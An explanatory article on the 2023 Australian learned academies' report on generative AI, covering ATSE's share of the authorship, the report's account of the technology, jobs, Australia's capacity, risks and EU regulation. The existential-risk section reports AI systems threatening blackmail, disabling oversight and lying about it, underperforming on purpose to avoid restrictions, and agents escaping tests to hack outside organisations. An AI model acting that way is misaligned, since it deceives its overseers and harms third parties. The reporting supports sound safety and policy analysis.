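# ATSE and Australia's 2023 rapid response report on generative AI

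## How the report was commissioned and what ATSE contributed, February to March 2023

The rapid response report on generative AI is a 29-page survey that Australia's learned academies wrote for the federal government in February and March 2023. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), through which the country's five academies work together, organised the writing and delivered the report on 24 March. Three of the five took part, including the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), an independent body of elected experts whose Fellows use the letters FTSE after their names. The government published the report on 1 June 2023, the day it opened a public consultation on AI.

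*Generative AI* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) dealt with two kinds of system. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write. "Multimodal foundation model" (MFM) is the report's term for a general model that learns from several kinds of data, such as text and images. ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM, made these systems a matter for ministers. The American company OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, and five days later it had more than a million users, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023), a briefing note from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C).

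PM&C officials had little experience or guidance on AI to draw on. In the same note, written on 13 February 2023, they said that the department did not use ChatGPT, that nobody had reviewed its security, and that the Australian Cyber Security Centre had given them no specific guidance on it. The department's main experience of AI was a trial chatbot that answered staff questions about their enterprise agreement. In a brief for the May budget hearings, officials still wrote that no single agency led on AI policy.

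The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was more alarmed. In the first sitting fortnight of February, it sent its minister, Ed Husic, a briefing marked "Urgent" in which officials called for a "rapid response" on ChatGPT. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023) describes the briefing, which became public through a freedom of information request. The rapid response report may have originated in that call, since Husic requested it within weeks. The link is only a plausible guess, though, because officials could use "rapid response" for any urgent work.

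### Who asked for it

According to the report's publication page (Australia's Chief Scientist, 2023), Husic requested the report in February 2023 from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which then commissioned it. The council advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science.

At the National Press Club in Canberra on 22 March, Paul Karp of *The Guardian* asked Husic what the government was doing about harmful AI, mentioning that the newest version of ChatGPT could explain memes and had got a human to pass a CAPTCHA test for it. Husic replied that he had "quietly, about a month ago" asked the NSTC to look into the technology, and that Bell was heading the work. That would put the request around 22 February. The exchange is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' transcript, *Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*.

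Other official wording varies slightly. Australia's Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council 15th meeting* (2023), the council's record of its next meeting, describes the report as "commissioned by Minister Husic" and delivered by the council. In a speech the following year, available on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources website, Husic said "we commissioned" the council. ACOLA thanked the government for acting "through" the NSTC. These accounts describe the same events but use "commissioned" for different steps.

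Crediting the report to Cathy Foley is harder to reconcile with that chain. Foley, a physicist, was Australia's Chief Scientist at the time, and in June 2023 the law firm Cowell Clarke called the document the Chief Scientist's report in *Generative AI*. The mistake is easy to make because Foley's office published the document and hosted it on its website, and a library catalogue entry for the report (Bell and colleagues) lists "Australia's Chief Scientist" as the publisher.

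Foley was formally involved through her other role as the NSTC's Executive Officer, in which she kept the council's program of work moving. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, chaired the council, and Husic was his deputy. When the council met on 29 March, five days after the report was delivered, Bell presented the AI findings. Foley led the discussion of the council's work plan and reported on a separate project, the revision of the national science priorities.

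Foley had expected the request, though. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, she warned that Canberra might have to speed up its policymaking on ChatGPT (van Leeuwen, *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly*, 30 January 2023). Public Spectrum's *Chief scientist warns government on ChatGPT*, an edited version of that story, adds that she expected the government to ask her office for a report on AI. That forecast is the nearest thing to a statement of her own on the matter. She may have encouraged Husic in private, as a Chief Scientist well might, but in public she attributed the request to the government.

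### Two questions, and a format that avoids advice

The council asked what the opportunities and risks of applying LLMs and MFMs would be over the next two, five and ten years. It also asked what strategies other advanced economies had put in place, since the launch of models like ChatGPT, to deal with the opportunities and impacts of AI.

Husic told the Press Club that he had asked the council how the technology got to this point, how it would evolve, what the implications were, and how governments should respond. The written commission almost entirely dropped the last question and instead requested a factual account of what other governments were doing. Brookes, in *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan*, took the minister's words at face value, and readers of that headline could fairly have expected a plan, which the commission didn't request.

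The second question was also hard to answer in March 2023 because ChatGPT had been out for less than four months, and governments rarely produce a strategy that quickly. Some early responses came just too late to include. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, ordered its ban on ChatGPT on 31 March, a week after the report was delivered. Any answer written in March therefore had to rely on policies that predated ChatGPT.

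The report gave no advice because rapid response information reports normally make no recommendations. Experts write them in weeks by synthesising existing research, and other experts review them. They aren't government policy. The format follows the Rapid Research Information Forum, which Foley's predecessor, Alan Finkel, convened in 2020 so that ministers could put urgent questions about COVID-19 to researchers and get short, reviewed answers. At Davos, Foley said that when the government asks her a question, she goes to the research community for an answer of "1500 words flat" and then tells ministers, "There you are, do what you want with it."

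The argument for working this way is that ministers get evidence without a lobbying position, and experts who would never agree on a policy can still agree on a summary. The drawback is that somebody else must decide what to do about the evidence. Even without recommendations, the choice of which risks to describe and which foreign laws to use as examples influences readers to some degree.

At 29 pages, the generative AI report was far longer than Foley's 1,500 words. ACOLA could build on *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a book-length study it had published in 2019 with Bell among its authors. The study could supply a good deal on ethics and regulation but very little on chatbots, because it predated ChatGPT by more than three years.

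### Who wrote it, and how much of it was ATSE's

Four professors were lead authors. Bell, an anthropologist, directed the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University and had spent many years at the chipmaker Intel, where she was a vice president and Senior Fellow. Husic mistakenly told the Press Club that she had sat on Intel's board. Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas are media scholars who led the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre spread over several universities. Shazia Sadiq is a computer scientist at the University of Queensland. Bell and colleagues also acknowledged 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers.

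The report's first appendix lists these people with their affiliations, which allows a rough measure of ATSE's share:

| Role | People | ATSE Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authors | 4 | 2 (Bell and Sadiq) |
| Expert contributors | 24 | 6 |
| Peer reviewers | 7 | 2 |

That makes ten of 35, a bit under three in ten. Three members of ATSE's staff also supported production.

The humanities academy has a stronger claim than ATSE to be listed first, because three of the four lead authors were its Fellows and two were ATSE's. Bell belongs to both academies. None of the four was listed with the postnominal letters of the Academy of Science, the third academy to contribute. ADM+S, which isn't an academy, also supplied two lead authors, and it named other researchers of its own as participants, including José-Miguel Bello y Villarino of the University of Sydney.

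The number of Fellows involved is a limited measure of ATSE's role, however. Academies elect Fellows for their career achievements, and a Fellow who contributes to a report is not necessarily writing on the academy's behalf. Bell could have led this one as a member of the NSTC or as head of her school, with no mention of ATSE. In that sense, the three staff members are a better sign of what ATSE did as an organisation than the ten Fellows are.

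In one respect, the headcount understates ATSE's contribution, because the only computer scientist among the four lead authors, Sadiq, was an ATSE Fellow. The other three came from anthropology and media studies. A reader commenting under Brookes's article complained that the NSTC's expert members came from fields such as anthropology, astronomy, plastic surgery and genomics, and asked why the government kept consulting people outside their fields. The commenter thought only the mathematician, Cheryl Praeger, was close to the subject. The complaint had a point about the council, but it has less force against the report because the council went outside its own membership for most of the work.

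ATSE has variously called the report "co-led by ATSE", "co-authored by ATSE" and "ATSE's report". The first description is defensible if it means that two of the four leads were Fellows. The second is a stretch, since the named authors are individuals. The third is wrong on any ordinary reading, because ACOLA convened the work, two other academies contributed, and the Chief Scientist's office published it. ATSE was more careful on the day of release. It listed the report among its publications but described it as convened by ACOLA. It also posted ACOLA's statement, ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), which lists ATSE as one of three contributors. ACOLA's *Rapid Response Information Report* has the same wording.

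The academies of social sciences and of health and medicine were not among the three academies involved. Individual social scientists could still contribute, and half the lead authors were media scholars. When the NSTC discussed the findings on 29 March, its members talked about productivity, future jobs, misinformation and regulation. The first two are questions for economists, but the social sciences academy, which covers economics, had no formal part in the work.

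### Independence and peer review

ACOLA called the report independent. It was independent of the AI companies and, as far as anyone can tell, of the department, but less so of the council that commissioned it. Bell, whom Brookes lists among the NSTC's six expert members, led the writing and then presented the findings to her own colleagues on the council. This is fairly normal for an advisory council, since its members are there to lend their expertise, and nothing suggests that it biased the conclusions. But the outside check had to come from the other authors and the reviewers.

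The report's conflict-of-interest statement also discloses that many contributors had worked on studies the report cites. This was almost unavoidable given Australia's small pool of AI researchers, and a panel with no published work on the subject would have been worse. It could still have skewed the choice of studies, because people short of time turn first to the literature they know best, which is their own. A centre with two of the four lead authors will also tend to see the problem as its own researchers have framed it. The disclosure lets readers allow for this, but they can't tell from it which studies a different panel would have chosen.

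If the request went out around 22 February, everyone involved had about thirty days to find contributors and to write, review and revise the report. Even a request on 1 February would have left them only 51 days. On 22 March, two days before delivery, Husic said at a lunch that the work "will be tested by colleagues" and "will be peer reviewed as well". If the review had not yet started, the reviewers had only a couple of days. His use of the future tense is weak evidence of that, however, and the review may already have been under way.

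In that time, seven competent readers can catch a wrong description of how a model works or point out a law that the authors have missed, but they can't search the literature systematically or check claims for which no independent research exists yet. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the newer model behind Karp's question, on 14 March, ten days before delivery. Authors and reviewers depended on OpenAI for most of what anyone knew about it.

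## What the report said about the technology and its opportunities

Before ChatGPT, Australian policy papers on AI mostly described analytic AI, which sorts or recognises things that already exist. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 roadmap published by the national science agency, CSIRO, discussed software that identifies skin cancers in photographs, a farm robot that tells weeds from crops, and 2,400 sensors on Sydney Harbour Bridge that show engineers where to do maintenance (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019). Generative AI produces something new, and Bell and colleagues had to explain to ministers how it does so.

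### How the models work

An LLM relies on a program called a tokeniser, which first cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each distinct token a number. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and each error slightly adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. To answer a question, the trained model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training favours likely text whether or not it is true, so a fluent answer can be wrong.

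The report pointed out that ChatGPT is more than its model, because it also processes text before and after the model runs. OpenAI can add instructions to a user's request, refuse the request, or block the answer before it reaches the user. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two products.

The report also stated that these models "are not intelligent". This was a sensible warning in March 2023 against treating fluent text as a sign of understanding. But whether the models are intelligent depends on what intelligence is, which a description of how they work can't settle. The statement would also have badly misled a minister who took it as a limit on what the models would be able to do. In the same month, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) suggested in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study that the report used for its labour estimates, that LLMs might eventually do any task people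 typically do at a computer. By 2026 models could search the web, work through problems in a separate reasoning mode and carry out long pieces of skilled work, still by predicting tokens.

The report wrongly stated that GPT-4 "will be trained on 100 trillion parameters", although its own footnote gave the model's size as unknown. Developers train models on data, and the training adjusts the parameters. The future tense was also out of date, since GPT-4 was already on sale. The 100 trillion figure was an online rumour that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed in January. It was also implausible, because 100 trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 terabytes. OpenAI would have needed 2,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one copy of the model.

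The law firm Cowell Clarke repeated the mistake in its June 2023 paper on the report, telling clients that "ChatGPT-4" was trained on 100 trillion parameters, against "a mere 175 billion" for its predecessor. The firm probably took the number from the report, and it stated it as fact. The report's argument doesn't depend on the figure, but a 570-fold jump in one generation would make catching up look more hopeless than it was.

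### Six stages, and where harm can be reduced

The report's first table divides the life of a model into six stages. A developer can reduce harm at each of them:

| Stage | What happens | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns from a very large dataset | Choosing and cleaning the data |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model further on selected examples and human ratings | Rewarding helpful, harmless answers |
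| Input and output filtering | Software checks requests and answers | Blocking the harmful ones |
| Pre-release testing | Testers try to make the system fail | Fixing faults before anyone relies on it |
| Release | The developer gives people access | Limiting who can use the system, and for what |
| Monitoring | The developer watches how people use it | Correcting faults and cutting off misuse |

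The sequence fits a product like ChatGPT, where one company trains the model, runs it on its own computers and can change it at any time. It fits less well when a developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the filters, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw that copy. Only the safeguards from training come with the model, and further training can weaken those.

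Most Australian organisations enter this sequence late. A bank or government department that builds on a foreign model can filter, test and monitor its own system, but it cannot influence what the model learned in pre-training.

### The technology stack

Bell and colleagues used the word "stack" for all the technologies that a generative AI system needs. Chips, data centres and cloud services are at the bottom. The training data and the model come next, followed by the work of deploying and updating the model. Application programming interfaces (APIs) let other software send requests to the model, and the apps that people use are at the top. A hospital that buys a note-taking assistant may depend on four or five companies, even if it deals with only one.

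Regulators can therefore act on parties other than the model's developer. They can set conditions for a data centre, a data supplier, an API provider or the business that sells the app, and choose whichever is closest to the harm or easiest to reach. For example, in its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) committed to restricting access to "nudify" tools through app stores and search engines, which doesn't require finding every developer. A parliamentary committee has also recommended conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

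However, many of the companies are overseas. An Australian regulator can easily oversee a local app business or a data centre in Sydney, but it has much less control over decisions a developer makes in California before the model reaches Australia.

### Opportunities, and the evidence on jobs

Most of the opportunities are at the top of the stack. The report identified opportunities across the economy, from banking and finance to public services, education and the creative industries. People in these sectors spend much of their day reading, writing and answering questions, which is the work that LLMs speed up most directly. Software built around a model can often do more than a chatbot alone. Eloundou and colleagues gave the example of Casetext, a legal research tool that searches real documents to reduce the risk that the model invents details of a case.

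Their study also supplied the report's best-known labour estimate, that in 19% of US jobs, at least half the tasks are exposed to LLMs. A task counts as exposed if access to an LLM, or to software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. This definition does not specify whether the worker then does more or loses the job.

The researchers took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately put each task into one of three groups: no exposure, exposure to an LLM on its own, or exposure only with additional software that somebody could build. For the 19% figure, the researchers counted tasks in the last group at half weight. A job with ten equally important tasks therefore reaches the halfway mark if ChatGPT alone could speed up two of them and future software could speed up another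 six.

The estimate depends heavily on that future software. With the language and coding abilities that existed at the time and no extra tools, the human raters put 3% of US workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed. When they counted all the extra software in full, the share rose to as much as 49%. The 19% figure counts the software at half weight, which is a judgement call. A weight of a quarter or three quarters would also have been reasonable.

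The ratings are also questionable. Some of the human raters were the researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and the rest were contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew LLMs well but not most of the jobs they were judging, and barbers came out with fairly high exposure. GPT-4 and the humans agreed 81% of the time on whether an LLM alone would speed up a task, but they would have agreed roughly 75% of the time by chance, because each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed.

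The estimate used no Australian ratings, so it does not apply directly to Australia. Exposure was high in industries that process information and low in mining and agriculture, which make up more of Australia's economy than of America's. Australia's overall exposure might therefore be lower.

Later unemployment figures also cannot prove the 19% right or wrong, because the study did not forecast job losses or give a timetable. Adoption is easier to observe. The Australian Government reported in March 2026 that 40% of small and medium businesses had adopted AI. That is a large share for such a young technology, but it includes firms that only use AI to draft an occasional email as well as firms whose work AI has transformed.

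### Why there was no two, five and ten-year forecast

The report described forecasting the opportunities ten years out as "almost impossible" because the technology was changing so fast. It did not give separate answers for the three periods in the NSTC's question.

This was a fair response for the ten-year horizon. The largest effects of a general-purpose technology such as electricity come from inventions and ways of working that people later build around it, which nobody can list in advance. Eloundou and colleagues declined to put dates on their estimates for similar reasons. OpenAI also released GPT-4 while the report was being finished, which probably discouraged predictions about 2033.

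The argument is much weaker for two years. This was the part of the question the report was best able to answer, but it treated all three periods as one. Coding assistants and legal research tools were already on the market in March 2023, so the report could have identified which uses would probably spread first and which needed software that didn't exist yet. Even a rough order would have helped a minister decide which workers to train first.

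### Could Australia build any of this?

The report warned that "a small number of large multinational and primarily US-based technology companies" held the resources for generative AI, and that this posed risks for Australia. It named Google and Microsoft. Australia had skills in computer vision, robotics and the social and governance side of AI, but its core capacity in large language models was "relatively weak".

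That last judgement got attention in the press, but its citation doesn't support it. The report cites Desmond, Duesterwald and colleagues (2022), *A No-Code Low-Code Paradigm for Authoring Business Automations Using Natural Language*, a paper by IBM researchers in the United States who wanted office workers to be able to automate tasks without programming. They tested how well several language models could translate a plain-English business rule, such as a condition for approving a loan, into a restricted language that a computer can execute. On loan rules, their best model produced exactly the correct translation 99% of the time. The paper doesn't discuss Australia or any country's research capacity. Someone may have attached the wrong reference in the rush to finish, but as it stands the claim rests on the report authors' own expertise.

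Aiden Roberts, who runs the medical simulation start-up SimConverse, disagreed with this assessment. He told Jones, in *New government report reveals fears that Australia will fall behind on AI*, that foundation models weren't especially complicated to build and that "virtually every advanced sovereign nation" could compete, pointing to the United Arab Emirates, which had quickly entered the field. But he also thought that Australian universities had lagged in teaching deep learning, the method behind LLMs, and that every major one needed its own cluster of AI chips. His disagreement was about what Australia could do if it spent the money, which is compatible with its being weak in 2023.

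The report also made an error about skills. It gave a figure of 161,000 AI specialists "globally by 2030", but that number is the upper end of the CSIRO roadmap's estimate for Australia alone. Hajkowicz and colleagues had analysed more than 4 million Australian job advertisements and estimated that the country's industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 specialists by 2030, up from 6,600 at the time.

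The slip matters because it makes Australia's shortage look trivial. If the whole world needed 161,000 specialists, Australia's share by population would be around 500. The country already had 33,000 AI workers in 2023, according to Tech Council of Australia figures cited in TechRepublic's *Australia Could Have 200,000 AI Tech Workers by 2030*. The council's forecast of 200,000 by 2030 is higher than CSIRO's, perhaps partly because it includes people who market and sell AI products.

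Data was a more promising area. The report pointed to public collections such as Trove, the National Library's online archive of digitised newspapers and other material, which could help a model learn about Australian history and language. Such collections can't make up for a lack of computing power, however. Three years later, the Australian Government was still "exploring opportunities" to open up valuable datasets for pilot AI projects.

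### Australia's capacity in 2026

The report's list of strengths has held up well. In March 2026 the Australian Government named computer vision, field robotics, smart sensors, AI evaluation and multimodal AI as areas where Australian research leads. It did not include LLMs, even though governments tend to be generous about their own country's research.

Australia's computing capacity is harder to judge. The country attracted US$6.7 billion of data-centre investment in 2024, which the government counts as the second-highest total in the world. But *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that experts were still warning in September 2026 about weak investment in domestic supercomputing and reliance on foreign cloud platforms. A data centre in Australia may belong to a foreign company and serve that company's customers, which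 is why the parliamentary committee wanted some capacity reserved for domestic use.

The government has also been pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in Australia (Information Age, 2026, *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*). Local technology companies told a Senate committee in October that this wasn't enough, and that the government should build domestic capability and buy from Australian firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). These companies would gain from such a policy, but a frontier model trained in Australia by an American company would still leave the resources in the same hands that the 2023 report identified as a concern.

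The best test of "relatively weak" is whether an Australian company can build a large model itself. In November 2026 Trellis Data, a Canberra company with defence contracts, launched Agentaus 1, a 220-billion-parameter model that it described as developed in Australia. Telecompaper noted in *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia* that the company claimed a global ranking of 43 but didn't identify the benchmark.

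Then the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, tested the model with web search, reasoning and randomness switched off. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reports that Agentaus 1 avoided a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, denied that internment camps exist in Xinjiang, and gave some answers in almost exactly the words of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that the federal government had banned from its devices. The tester didn't get DeepSeek's exact wording in the company's web app, where users can't switch those features off.

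Trellis Data told Information Age that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, which carries "no weights, no knowledge, no opinions", and that its model for national security clients has never used it. The company is right about tokenisers, because a table of text fragments can't make a model deny that camps exist. But that also means the tokeniser can't explain the matching answers. They could come from building on DeepSeek's parameters, as the think tank suspects, or from training a new model on text that DeepSeek produced. The company didn't comment when asked whether DeepSeek was the foundation. Until it explains where the answers came from, Agentaus 1 is weak evidence that Australia can build a large model without borrowing from someone else's.

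## What the report said about risks and regulation

Australia's dependence on foreign models limits its control over their risks, which the report sorted into three categories. Technical system risks are faults in the model itself. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Why the humanities are essential to artificial intelligence*, a summary by one of the three contributing academies, lists the main concerns as reliability, accuracy, safety, privacy, bias and whether anyone can explain the model's answers. Contextual and social risks depend on where an organisation uses the model. They include threats to human rights in law enforcement, health and social services, as well as routine uses that reproduce existing inequalities. Systemic social and economic risks affect even people who never use AI. The concentration of most resources in a few American companies, which the report raised as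 a concern, fits this category.

A single fault can create technical, contextual and systemic risks. If a model invents a drug dose, that is a technical failure. It becomes a contextual one if a clinic with no pharmacist relies on the answer, and the harm is systemic if this happens often enough that patients stop trusting medical information online. The developer can work on the technical problem and the clinic on the contextual one, but nobody in particular is responsible for the systemic one.

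### How the harm arises

Answers invented by AI do harm when people believe them. In early April 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison over a bribery scandal in which he was actually the whistleblower. The problem has shrunk since then but hasn't gone away. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that current techniques still can't make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes settings.

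Bias in health care often starts in the records. If doctors have tended to miss a condition in women, the records will understate how common it is in women, and a model trained on them will miss it too. In policing, the error can reinforce itself. Arrest records partly reflect where police patrolled. If a system sends more patrols to the same suburbs, police will make more arrests there, and the system will appear to have been right.

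Generative AI also makes deception easier. The report was concerned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, and about large numbers of false submissions to parliament. Organised letter campaigns used to be easy to spot because the letters were nearly identical. An LLM can write a thousand letters that differ in argument and tone, and committee staff must then either read them all or start discounting submissions from people they don't know. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, report that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that such manipulation was not yet widespread.

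Australians were already worried about opaque decisions for which no one was accountable. Someone who loses a payment can't contest the reasons if nobody knows them, and the agency can blame its supplier, which can blame the model's developer. While the academics were writing, a royal commission was investigating Robodebt, an automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Robodebt used simple income averaging, which any official could have explained. So a transparent method doesn't guarantee that anyone will take responsibility for the result, although an opaque one makes responsibility easier to avoid.

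The report's privacy concern was that developers scrape personal data from the web without asking. Once a model has learned from the data, removing one person's details is difficult because they aren't stored in one place. A further problem involves First Nations data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about their communities, cultures and lands. Privacy law mostly protects individuals, so it offers little help when a model learns a story or language that belongs to a whole community.

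Energy and water use is the most physical of the harms. Chips need electricity both to train a model and to answer each request, and many data centres evaporate water to cool the chips. Users see none of this, and the burden falls partly on people who share the local grid and water supply. This resource use is also in tension with Australia's wish to attract more data centres.

Economic harm can likewise be hard to see in national data. Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, from the United States and Denmark, in which AI had no discernible effect on overall employment. But they also cite research on one online labour platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release, about when the academies delivered their report.

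### Why the usual remedies may not be enough

The report doubted that having a person check the output, the obvious safeguard, would suit systems whose main benefit is speed at scale. If a department sent 10,000 AI-written letters a day, checking each for five minutes would take 833 hours, the daily work of about 110 full-time staff. That would use up much of what the department hoped to save. If reviewers checked only a sample, most errors would go out. If they hurried, they might show what Bengio and colleagues call "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

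Human review still makes sense for rare and serious decisions, such as removing a child from a family. For other decisions, an organisation has to rely more on testing a system before using it and monitoring it afterwards, or else not use it for that purpose.

The report also argued that risk management works better for technical risks than for social or systemic ones. Risk management means identifying a possible harm, estimating its likelihood and severity, reducing it, and checking whether the reduction worked. A developer can do this with wrong answers by measuring the error rate, changing the model and measuring again. Social harm is harder to measure because it depends on the setting and on what the people affected consider unfair. Systemic harm may be no one's risk to manage. For example, a thousand employers could each sensibly decide to hire one fewer graduate, and none of them would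 see a problem in their own risk register.

This is a good argument, and one of the report's more useful ones for a government choosing what to regulate. But the technical half has become harder to rely on since 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which the results of tests before release don't reliably predict how a system behaves in use. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when tested, the developer may not learn much from measuring its error rate twice.

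### Existential risk

The report only briefly mentioned existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It said ChatGPT had amplified concern about this risk among experts and the public, and then warned about polarised debate. It did not analyse loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, or catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon.

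There were decent reasons for this in March 2023. The authors were short of time and space, and much of the research on loss of control was theoretical, whereas biased decisions and invented answers were already hurting people. A minister could also address those harms under existing Australian laws. The debate was becoming polarised too. On 22 March an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful models, and a short report that took a side might have lost readers on the other.

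The report could have set out what experts disagreed about and why, without taking a side. A minister hearing about the risk of extinction for the first time would want to know that, and a warning about the tone of the debate doesn't help them judge who is right. The council had also asked about the next ten years. If the technology was changing too fast to forecast its opportunities over that period, the report had no basis for setting aside its worst outcomes.

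Some evidence was also available. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Bell's own university, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", an exchange that Bengio and colleagues give as an example. The CAPTCHA story that Paul Karp put to Husic at the Press Club came from a safety test in which outside researchers checked whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. GPT-4 couldn't, but OpenAI had thought the question worth testing, and its published safety document for the model also discussed the risk of it helping with weapons. A page on this would have been enough, and leaving it out is hard to defend, even allowing for the deadline.

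The 2026 international report gives loss of control eight pages. The comparison is a little unfair, because more than 100 experts contributed to it and most of the experiments it describes took place after 2023. Its scope is nonetheless almost a mirror image of the Australian one:

| Risk | Australian report, 2023 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | Covered | Covered |
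| Deepfakes and manipulation | Covered | Covered |
| Bias | Covered | Left to other assessments |
| Privacy | Covered | Left to other assessments |
| Environmental effects | Covered | Left to other assessments |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No analysis | Covered |
| Loss of control | No analysis | Covered |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous year's edition had dealt with bias, privacy and the environment, so neither document would give a minister a full account of the risks.

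The report divides the question of loss of control into three parts: whether AI systems will have the capabilities to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use those capabilities that way, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. These attempts usually failed in basic ways, or researchers caught them, and the report concluded that current systems couldn't cause loss of control.

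That conclusion predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and nothing in Stanciuc's account suggests that the companies couldn't stop their agents. Still, a serious case would probably also include escaping from a test and attacking an outside computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

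Liming Zhu of CSIRO represented Australia on the international report's expert panel. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a web summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, which it updated in June 2026. The summary mentions cyberattacks, misleading information and labour market risks, but not loss of control or biological weapons.

### Binding rules and self-regulation

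To answer the council's second question, the report divided other governments into two groups. The EU, China and Indonesia had chosen binding regulation, and Canada was moving that way. The United States, Singapore and Thailand relied on self-regulation, in which companies decide for themselves whether to follow published principles.

This division is fairly rough. American companies still had to obey laws on discrimination and consumer protection when they used AI, so "self-regulation" meant only that there was no general AI law. Countries also changed their approaches. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Canada's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed the same month, when the prorogation of Parliament ended unfinished government bills.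 China went further in the direction the report described and brought in rules for generative AI in August 2023.

The EU's AI Act, the most important of these laws, was still a draft in March 2023. It is risk-based, with heavier duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The report suggested that the Act might leave out general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The European Commission's first draft had indeed left them out, and the Council, which represents member governments, and the Parliament added them later, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

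However, an appendix to the report stated that the Council's text put such systems out of scope, and the source it cited contradicts this. The Council of the EU's December 2022 press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act*, describes new provisions that would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI when it became part of a high-risk system, with a later, more detailed legal act specifying how. The report's authors may have read the phrase "instead of direct application" as an exemption. The draft was already moving towards covering these models three months before the report predicted that it might not.

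The final Act does cover them. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among them. Companies that want to sell such models in Europe must now manage these risks, which the Australian report didn't analyse.

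Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, and most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them comply. The EU's system therefore combines the report's two groups.

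The agent hacks may be the first big test. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. An exemption for research is the obstacle, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter think the companies could still be liable for poor risk assessment, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers this.

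The high-risk rules, which were central to the report's account of the Act, have been delayed, and the part that the report thought might be missing has taken effect first. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for the high-risk rules.

### Australian law and the five areas

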